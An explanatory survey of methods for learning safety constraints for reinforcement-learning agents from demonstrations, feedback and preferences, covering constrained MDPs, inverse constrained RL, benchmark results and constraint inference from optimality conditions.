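# Learning safety constraints from data without learned reward functions

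## What a safety constraint is and what data can reveal about one

A safety constraint is a limit on what an AI system may do, stated separately from the goal that the system pursues. Researchers have developed several ways of learning such limits from data, most often from records of people who already respect them. A driver may take the longer of two roads to work every morning because she prefers it, or because the shorter road runs past a school and is closed to cars at that hour. Her trips look the same in both cases, but the difference matters when building a car that drives as she does. If the shorter road is closed and the car has learned only a preference for the longer one, it will take the closed road when it is late enough, whereas a car that has learned about the closure will not.

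Engineers can write some limits by hand, such as a top speed, but others are hard to put into a formula. For example, the safe gap between two cars merging on a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why constraints are worth learning.

### Rewards, costs and constraints

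The usual model of a task like driving is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the discounted return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

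$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which scores how much each state and action counts against a safety limit, and a threshold $d$. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the same discounted sum with $c$ in place of $r$. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own threshold.

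The inequality bounds an average, and averages tolerate bad cases. Suppose a collision costs 1, ends the trip, and is the only thing that costs anything, and ignore discounting. With $d = 0.01$, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies the constraint. That is a soft constraint. A hard constraint permits no violation. Liu and colleagues obtain one by lowering the threshold to the smallest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, then no costly state has any chance of occurring. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write the hard version moment by moment instead, with positive values of $c$ marking a violation:

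$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le 0\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

Algorithms for CMDPs commonly work by turning the constraint into a price. The price is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

When $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the reward $r - \lambda c$, where each unit of cost reduces the reward by $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues give a shortest-path example that matches the driver's situation well. The short route is worth 10 and the long one 9, but the expert always takes the long one. Either a ban on one state along the short route or any penalty greater than 1 for passing through that state would explain this choice.

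The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The multiplier rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when there is slack, but never below zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, contrast this with the common practice of fixing a penalty coefficient in advance. A fixed coefficient sets the rate at which the system trades safety against performance, but the developer finds out the resulting level of safety only after training. In one case they replicate, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters at zero. Hitting that target by adjusting the coefficient took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They grant that penalties suit quantities that are matters of preference, and that in convex problems the right coefficient recovers the constrained solution, if the developer knows it.

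Even with the right weight on cost, though, a merged reward may not enforce the constraint. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has a small example, recast here in terms of cost. There are two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. On the right, it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost $-1$. The average cost must not exceed zero. If the agent starts on the left with probability $\tfrac34$, the best policy that satisfies the constraint moves right from there with probability $\tfrac13$. Moving then adds $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac14$ to the average cost, which exactly offsets the $-\tfrac14$ from starts on the right. But if reward and cost are merged using the correct weight, $\lambda = 1$, moving right is worth $1 - 1 = 0$,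 the same as staying. Every policy is then optimal, including the one that always moves right and breaks the constraint.

This is because an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. So $r - \lambda c$ is useful for finding the constrained solution, but replacing the constraint with it can lose information. Much of the disagreement between people who learn rewards and people who learn constraints is about how much that loss matters.

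### Inverse reinforcement learning

All of this takes the reward and the cost as given. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first formalised the problem as finding a reward function under which a given policy, or set of trajectories, is optimal.

This requires an assumption about how people's behaviour follows from their rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model and list the three in common use. In the simplest, the expert acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational expert may take any action, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value. A maximum-causal-entropy expert maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which roughly models someone who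 avoids plans that fail after one mistake.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, whatever the model. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the driver's. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal choices unchanged. A driver who likes the long road makes the same trips as one who dislikes the short road. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy scores as far above the alternatives as possible.

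The ambiguity may do no harm if the aim is only to copy the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. According to Skalse and Abate, the danger lies in reusing a learned reward in a new environment.

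Constraints are ambiguous in the same way. A closure of the short road would explain the driver's trips, but so would a ban on every road she has never used.

### Three meanings of "without a learned reward"

Most work on constraint inference takes the reward as known and learns only the constraint. Zhang and colleagues, for example, study robots with a known reward function, an unknown constraint, and only safe demonstrations. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward is assumed known because many combinations of reward and constraint could account for the same demonstrations, and fixing the reward removes one of the two unknowns. If we know that the driver cares only about arriving early, her detour is good evidence of a closure. But if that premise is wrong and she took the detour because she likes the view, the method will infer a closure that does not exist.

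Another approach never estimates the unknown reward. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine drivers with different destinations and tastes, one turning left and another right, who all keep their distance and stay in lane. Their safety guarantee requires the demonstrations to be safe, but they need not be optimal, and nobody needs to know what each driver wanted. A designer later specifies a reward for the car's own task, such as going straight on, so that reward does not have to be learned either.

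A logical rule may not involve a reward at all. For example, "the car never enters the junction while the light is red" is true or false of a recorded trip, regardless of who was driving or why. Researchers who learn such rules from traces try to produce a formal specification, which is a requirement written in a mathematical language precise enough for a program to check.

Some methods fit none of these descriptions because they learn both the reward and the constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers the constraints that a group of experts shares and each expert's personal reward weights. Safe RLHF, a training method for language models, fits a reward function and a cost function to human comparisons. A learned cost function is mathematically the same kind of object as a reward function, because both assign a number to a state and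 an action. The cost differs in that it is used as a limit, though critics of constraint learning doubt that this is much of a difference.

### What each kind of data shows

Safe demonstrations are the most common data for learning constraints. If the expert obeyed the constraint, everything she did was permitted. Inferring what was forbidden requires a further assumption, typically that she would have taken a more rewarding path had it been allowed. Because safe demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid, some methods add a second dataset from policies that may break the constraint. In a real car or factory, one would rather not collect such data. Zhang and colleagues instead use a learned model of the robot's motion to generate higher-reward trajectories near the demonstrations, and treat these as evidence of what the expert had to avoid.

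Labelled examples can include unsafe behaviour as well as safe behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) take the reward as known and have an evaluator, human or automatic, label stretches of behaviour. The evaluator marks a stretch unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, so a safe label clears every state in the stretch, but an unsafe label doesn't show which states were unsafe. Their method gives each state the label of every stretch it appears in, then classifies the state by majority. If the feedback is accurate and covers every state, the method always classifies unsafe states correctly, because they never appear in a stretch labelled safe. Its only errors are safe states classified as unsafe, which can happen when a safe state usually appears in stretches that also contain an unsafe one. These errors are guaranteed to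 disappear only if the evaluator labels one state at a time.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a less demanding method. A person watches a robot, possibly in simulation, and ends each run when the robot first becomes unsafe. The final states of those runs are the unsafe examples. A couple of dozen can be enough, and the method needs no reward function. The region it learns depends on the observer's temperament, since a nervous person stops the robot earlier.

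Interventions are similar, except that the supervisor steps in while the system is doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that an intervention shows that a behaviour should stop but not what should replace it. In their example, a supervisor halts a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being halted by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and an algorithm that optimised only for avoiding interventions learned to stay up. How many policies remain acceptable depends on what the supervisor stops. Stopping every departure from the best action leaves only one, while stopping a single bad action in a single state leaves a great many. This ambiguity is a serious problem when teaching a task but less so when learning a constraint, since a constraint is supposed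 to rule things out and leave the goal to the reward. However, an action that draws no intervention may still lead to a state from which one is unavoidable.

Preference comparisons are cheap, because the person only has to say which of two trajectories is better. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their total costs:

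$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 100 to the cost of every trajectory leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can rank trajectories by safety but do not determine the threshold between safe and unsafe. Li and colleagues collect separate safe and unsafe labels to set that threshold.

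Even then, a second problem remains, because a soft constraint depends on average cost, and two cost functions can rank every trajectory identically but have different averages. Real costs tend to have a long tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to get into more trouble soon after. The standard model tends to produce a symmetric distribution, so it underestimates the average and makes a dangerous policy look acceptable. Li and colleagues respond by pushing the learned cost of unsafe trajectories above the threshold by more than a margin.

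In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) get more information from comparisons by ranking groups of demonstrations and allowing some gaps in the ranking to be wider than others, which conveys how severe each constraint is. But a preference may have nothing to do with safety. A passenger who prefers one ride to another may have found it safer, or just quicker. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that ordinary preferences mix the task with safety, while existing methods need someone to separate the two beforehand, through a known reward or distinct kinds of label.

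Researchers disagree about how to use this kind of evidence. Some assume the reward is known and locate the constraint by finding where an expert gave up reward. Lindner and colleagues argue that a varied enough set of safe demonstrations is sufficient to infer constraints even when the rewards are unknown. Advocates of formal specifications want the learned requirement in a form that a program can verify. Those who favour statistical guarantees accept that a learned constraint will sometimes be wrong and try to bound how often. Others argue that an ordinary learned reward, or a penalty added to a known reward, achieves the same result more simply.

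## Inferring constraints from reward the expert gave up

Methods that infer constraints from a known reward look for things the expert should have done, given that reward, but did not do. Suppose a driver takes a long road to work instead of a short one past a school. She also avoids hundreds of roads that lead nowhere near her office, but only the short road needs an explanation, because it is the only one she gave up a shorter drive to avoid.

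If an expert is perfect, meaning she earns the highest return that the constraint allows, then any path with a higher return must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise she would have taken it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for short departures from a demonstrated path, as long as the return includes the value of the best safe continuation afterwards. The argument requires no recorded accidents or examples labelled unsafe.

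Learning only the constraints also has a practical advantage. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task, such as reaching a destination quickly, is usually easy to write down. The other things are numerous, and people take them for granted, so it makes sense to write the task reward by hand and learn the constraints. A constraint learned separately can also apply to other vehicles or trips, as a speed limit does.

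Real experts are not perfect, though, and a driver will sometimes take the longer road for no reason. A usable method needs a threshold for how much reward an expert must give up before the choice counts as evidence of a constraint rather than a mistake.

### Ranking constraints by the paths they remove

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a nominal model, which is a model of the environment that has the right reward but lacks the constraints. For example, a nominal model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. A constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature, such as a type of ground. The aim is to find the constraints that best explain the demonstrations.

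They assume that the expert is roughly optimal, in the sense of the maximum-entropy model. The probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with return $R(\xi)$ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

if the constraints allow it, and zero if they do not. The number $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A path that pays one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely.

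Take a small map with three routes to the goal. One crosses a cell X and has a return of −4. The other two are detours around X, with returns of −6 each. With nothing forbidden, $Z = e^{-4} + 2e^{-6} \approx 0.0233$, and the probability that the expert takes one of the detours is

$$\frac{2e^{-6}}{Z} \approx 0.213.$$

If X is allowed, one detour around it would be unremarkable, but the probability that all ten demonstrations avoid it is $0.213^{10}$, or about 2 in 10 million. If X is forbidden, only the detours remain, so all ten are certain to avoid it. Forbidding X therefore multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by about five million.

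The same calculation works for any set of constraints $C$. If $C$ rules out none of the $N$ demonstrations in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, their likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}.$$

The product depends only on the demonstrations and the reward, so the choice of $C$ affects only $Z$. The best constraint removes the most probability from the nominal model without ruling out a demonstration. Ruling out a cell that no sensible route crosses removes almost no probability, even if the expert never went there, so the method can distinguish the closed road from roads that nobody wanted to take.

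Taken literally, this criterion has an absurd solution, which is to forbid everything that the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by adding small constraints one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature:

1. For each candidate, compute the fraction of trajectories that would touch it at least once under the current constraints.
2. Discard any candidate that would rule out a demonstration, and add the one with the largest fraction.
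3. Repeat until the best remaining candidate improves the fit by less than a threshold.

Finding the best set is a hard problem known as maximum coverage. Greedy selection always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the demonstrated paths and the paths the model predicts. Unlike the raw likelihood, it does not grow with the number of demonstrations. A constraint that removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so a new constraint must remove at least 9.5% of the remaining probability. In the example, X removes 79% and reduces the divergence by 1.55. If there were also a fourth route with a return of −10, its probability would be below 1% once X was excluded,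 so the algorithm would stop without ruling it out.

The example also shows that the algorithm can forbid a legal route when it has too few demonstrations. If the only demonstration follows the left-hand detour, then after the algorithm has forbidden X, the right-hand detour has a probability of one half but no demonstration uses it. Forbidding it reduces the divergence by 0.69, well above the threshold, so the algorithm forbids it. One demonstration along the right-hand detour would have prevented this.

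In simulations on a 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry found that false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With 100 demonstrations, every constraint the algorithm found was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were heading for the bottom right corner, so they had hardly any reason to make that move and gave up nothing by avoiding it. The omission does no harm in that task but would matter if the goal moved to the top left.

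They then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these were enough to make visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle but might also have marked more free squares.

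The method has two restrictions. It can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one person who carelessly walks through an obstacle can keep the algorithm from detecting it. The formula is also exact only in a deterministic environment. When outcomes are partly random, a path may have a high return because of luck, but the formula treats it as the expert's choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) addresses this by scoring the expert's plan by its expected return instead of the return of the path that resulted.

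### When the assumed reward is wrong

The assumed reward may be wrong, as with the driver who takes her detour for the view. Suppose the detours around X are shady and the walkers like shade, so each detour is really worth −3 to them. Ten detours in a row then have a probability of 0.18, and no constraint is needed to explain them. But a learner that still scores each detour at −6 will forbid X with the same five-million-fold confidence as before, and more demonstrations would make it more confident.

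In the test with the volunteers, Scobee and Sastry learned the walkers' reward rather than writing it by hand. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor, used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward to those walks, and then kept that reward fixed when the obstacle appeared. This approach needs behavior recorded without the constraint, so it works well when the constraint is new, like an added obstacle or a change in the law, but doesn't help with one that has always been there.

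*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* drops the assumption and estimates reward and constraints together. The algorithm sorts the demonstrations into groups, fits a set of reward weights to each group, and uses the same greedy search to find constraints that all the groups share. It repeats these steps with the improved estimates. The test environment was a small grid where nobody could enter the water, some experts preferred walking on grass, and others preferred rocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 for a greedy method with a fixed reward.

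Distinguishing the two kinds of expert made little difference. The error was 0.0267 with a single set of weights for everyone and 0.0233 with two, and individual runs varied by more than that gap. The method also banned some harmless cells that neither kind of expert had visited. If the reward can vary, an expert may have avoided a cell either because it was forbidden or because she did not want to go there, and twenty walks on a grid are not always enough to tell which.

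### Replacing the list of cells with a neural network

A greedy search needs a list of candidates, but there is no such list for a walking robot because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The search also needs to know how the environment responds to each action. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements in 2021 with the method that gave inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) its name.

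They illustrate the problem with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The robot learns in a simulator without the lion, so a policy that maximises reward there will take the lower bridge.

In place of a list of forbidden cells, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Its output is close to 1 if action $a$ is permitted in state $s$ and close to 0 if it is not. The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, and the cost of a step is $1-\zeta_\theta(s,a)$. Training alternates between the policy and the network:

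1. Train a policy in the simulator to maximise the known reward while keeping its cost under the current network close to zero.
2. Run this policy and collect its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise $\zeta_\theta$ on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's steps.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the policy behaves like the expert.

In the first round the network has learned nothing, so the policy takes the lower bridge. The expert never crosses it, so step 3 lowers its score. In the next round, the policy is penalized for crossing that bridge and switches to the best alternative. If that is the upper bridge, the policy and the expert take the same steps, the two adjustments cancel out, and learning stops. If it is a third route that the expert also avoided, the network learns to forbid that route next.

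The update in step 3 comes from the same likelihood that Scobee and Sastry maximised. The difficult part is $Z$, which is a sum over every possible trajectory. But the gradient of its logarithm is an average over the trajectories that the constrained model would produce, and a policy trained in step 1 can supply a sample of those. Write $g(\tau)$ for the change in $\theta$ that raises the logarithm of a trajectory's score fastest. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of expert trajectories and $\mathcal{S}$ the sample from the policy, the gradient of the average log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ is a difference of two means:

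$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}(g) - \operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{S}}(g).$$

Several adjustments make this work in practice. An extra term in the objective rewards the network for permitting things, which counteracts its tendency to forbid everything unfamiliar. The constraint is meant to be hard, but its limit is set slightly above zero because the network never outputs exactly 1, so no policy could meet a limit of zero. Training a policy takes a long time, so the network learns from each batch of trajectories several times before the algorithm returns to step 1. Every round still includes a full constrained training run, and some researchers propose dropping it and learning a penalty instead.

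Anwar and colleagues tested the loop on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Both run backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint stopped them from going more than three units back. ICRL matched the expert on both robots, as did a reward correction that added $\log\zeta$ to the known reward and used no separate constraint.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers transferred what was learned on Ant to two other agents, a small point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the ICRL constraint, both performed as well as an expert. With the reward correction, neither ever broke the constraint, but both earned less than an agent trained without the constraint, because the correction ruled out too much. This is evidence for learning the constraint separately, but it is narrow,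 since there were only two recipients and the constraint was a straight line across the floor.

### Unsafe states during training

The loop learns that the lower bridge is forbidden by sending a policy across it. This is harmless in a simulator without a lion, but on a real robot it would be the accident that the constraint should prevent. The early rounds are the most dangerous because the policy then goes wherever the reward is highest.

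A good simulator is not always available. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that without knowing how its environment behaves, an agent must physically visit new states to find out. The paper proposes two strategies for choosing where to explore to reduce the error in the inferred constraint as fast as possible. This shortens exploration but doesn't make the states the agent visits any safer.

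One alternative is to learn offline from a fixed dataset, but the main offline method needs a second dataset that may contain violations, so someone must already have risked violating the constraints to collect it. Zhang and colleagues replace that dataset with predictions from their learned motion model. They make small random changes to the expert's actions and keep those that raise the predicted return. Their method also uses the mathematical conditions for an optimal path.

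The experiments compared the two methods on five simulated robots. The constraint learner had 50,000 steps of safe expert behaviour, while the offline baseline had those and 200,000 further steps of mixed quality. Violations fell on all five robots, by between 35% and 97%. For an Ant with a barrier behind it, the average fell from 82 violating steps per 1,000-step run to 15. The robots still broke the constraint sometimes, and returns were lower on some tasks. The method depends on how accurate the motion model is away from the demonstrations, and it still requires a known reward. However, it can learn a constraint this way without anyone having to violate it.

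### Several tasks and one constraint

More demonstrations of the same task may not help to infer whether cells that the task doesn't require are unsafe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up.

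They describe constraint inference as a game between two players. The policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint. The constraint player looks at what the policy player did and picks, from a given class $\mathcal{F}$, the constraint that counts most heavily against the policy and least against the expert $\pi_E$. In symbols, the game is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E) - J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi),$$

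where $J_{r-\lambda c}$ is the total reward after subtracting $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. In effect, the constraint player makes it expensive to collect reward in ways that the expert declined.

Kim and colleagues set the cost limit in each round to the cost the expert would incur under the proposed constraint. The expert therefore always satisfies the limit, and since the policy player picks the best policy within it, that policy earns at least as much reward as hers. If the true constraint belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, one of the constraints proposed during the game yields a policy whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $T$ is the length of the task and $\bar\epsilon$ measures how far the constraint player's choices fell short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. As the game goes on, $\bar\epsilon$ tends to zero.

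The guarantee compares the policy with the expert on the expert's own task, and it holds even if the learned constraint is not the true one. The expert must be safe but does not have to be optimal. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraint was slightly wrong, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

A wrong constraint becomes a problem when the task changes. Training methods usually encourage a policy to act somewhat randomly, so it occasionally visits every reachable state. The constraint player can then gain by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. This leaves only a narrow corridor around the demonstrations, which is adequate for the old task but may make a new one impossible.

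With several tasks, each has its own known reward and expert, but the constraint player must choose a single constraint for all of them. This helps the learner rule out bans on harmless states. Suppose it has banned a patch of kitchen floor because the toast-maker never stepped on it. If another expert crosses that patch on the way to the sink, the ban is no longer possible. More tasks also help the learner find states that really are forbidden, because a new reward can give an expert a reason to enter them. For example, if moving up and to the left on a grid is banned, an expert heading for the top left reveals this by taking a longer route, while an expert heading for the bottom right would have no reason to make that move anyway.

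Kim and colleagues proved that learning from enough tasks gives near-expert safety and reward on new ones, if old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the task's length. The guarantee is only for the average over tasks, so safety or reward may still be poor on a particular new task. It doesn't cover tasks of an unfamiliar kind.

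The idea was tested in a maze where an Ant robot had to reach ten different goals. In the training version, the robot could walk through the walls, but this carried a penalty that the learner did not see, so it had to infer the walls from the experts' detours. Learning from one goal's data produced walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them or taking the strictest also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten goals roughly recovered the maze, and the policies matched the experts after the first round.

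### What the benchmarks found

For several years every new method came with its own test environments, which made comparison difficult. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set. Five environments simulate robots with a limit on their position. The other two put a car into highway traffic reconstructed from recordings of real vehicles, with a limit on either its speed or its distance from other cars. The experts were trained agents that knew the true constraint, so the inferred constraint could be checked against it. Human drivers would have been more realistic, but nobody knows exactly which constraints they follow.

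The benchmark compared four methods. The first is a reward correction like the one Anwar and colleagues tried. The second trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish expert trajectories from the policy's. The third is ICRL, and the fourth is VICRL, a Bayesian variant that learns a distribution over constraints. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the final policy broke the true constraint.

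| Environment | Reward correction | Classifier | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

In the 2022 results, no method was best throughout, and ICRL violated a simple position limit in most runs on two of the five robots. The reward correction appears to avoid violations well on the highway, but a car that barely does its task can easily avoid speeding. Its reward averaged −19.3 in the speed task and −17.0 in the distance task, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

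The benchmark also included experts who violated the constraint. In one environment, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert trajectories contained a violation, and the learned policies broke the constraint more often as this share rose. ICRL was the most robust, but it also did markedly worse at 80%. Small random disturbances to the robots' movements were mostly harmless and sometimes reduced violations by making the learned constraint stricter.

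More recently, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, question whether the learner should produce a constraint at all. They criticise ICRL for judging whole trajectories. Because a trajectory's score is the product of its steps' scores, ten steps that are each 90% likely to be safe get a combined score of only 35%. One doubtful step can make the steps around it count as unsafe, and the policy may become too cautious. The opposite failure also occurs, when a path through doubtful states has such a high reward that the policy takes it anyway.

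SafeQIL estimates the value of individual actions, meaning the total reward an agent can expect after taking them. A second network estimates the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, a penalty that grows as the state looks less like those the expert visited. SafeQIL also discourages the value of an action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding the value at the most similar demonstrated state. Valuing actions individually lets an agent that has strayed still recognize the benefit of returning to safety, whereas a score for the whole trajectory would already treat the attempt as a failure.

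Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that have to move around hazards. The table shows the average cost per episode, with the reward in brackets. The "Unconstrained" agent maximises only the task reward, and the two figures for ICRL come from different settings.

| Task | Unconstrained | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
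|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 (27.5) | 63 (23.2); 43 (−0.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Drive in a circle | 392 (58.8) | 178 (28.4); 34 (8.2) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 222 (0.3); 146 (−15.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box | 245 (1.5) | 203 (0.0); 179 (1.2) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than ICRL on every task. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three tasks, but on two of those its reward was far below zero. SafeQIL's rewards on these two tasks were slightly negative, so it did not accomplish much there either. The last column shows that the human demonstrator never incurred any cost, and on three tasks earned much more reward than SafeQIL did. The demonstrations contained a safe and effective way of doing each task, but none of the methods recovered it.

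SafeQIL's values mix the task with safety, so it gives up a separate constraint that could be transferred to a robot with a different task, as Anwar and colleagues did with Ant. It also needs the task reward and learns partly by acting in the environment, so both earlier objections still apply.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros doubled their dataset three times on two of the tasks, up to 320 demonstrations, nearly all the methods generally got worse, including theirs. This is odd because, in Scobee and Sastry's theory, additional safe demonstrations can only show that more of the map is safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets contained different responses to almost identical situations.

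## Inferring unsafe regions from optimality conditions

A maximum-likelihood method picks the constraint that best explains the demonstrations, even if several others explain them almost as well. Researchers in control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, use methods that mark a state as unsafe only if it is unsafe under every explanation that fits. For example, if a driver's detour makes sense only if one particular road is closed, these methods mark that road as unsafe, but if closing either of two roads would explain the detour, they mark neither.

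Control theorists usually describe an expert as minimising a quantity such as path length or energy, which is the same as maximising a reward equal to its negative. They call this quantity a cost, but it is unrelated to the safety costs of a CMDP, so "effort" is a clearer word for it.

### Sampling paths that the expert passed up

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner knows the expert's objective, how the system moves, and where each demonstration had to start and end. Only the unsafe region is unknown. By the same reasoning as before, any path that meets the known requirements and does better on the expert's objective than the demonstration must enter the unsafe region.

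Hit-and-run sampling finds such paths by treating each whole path as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from the demonstration, the algorithm picks a random direction and computes how far it can move before the path no longer has a better objective value than the demonstration or breaks a known requirement. It then moves to a random point within that range and repeats the process from there.

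A cheaper path shows that there is a violation but not where. To locate it, the method divides the map into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every cell on a demonstration is safe, so those values add up to zero. Every cheaper path has at least one unsafe cell, so its values add up to one or more:

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1$$

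Suppose a path crosses cells 3 and 4, otherwise follows the demonstration, and scores better on the task's objective. At least one of these cells must be unsafe. If another demonstration crosses cell 4, then cell 3 must be unsafe.

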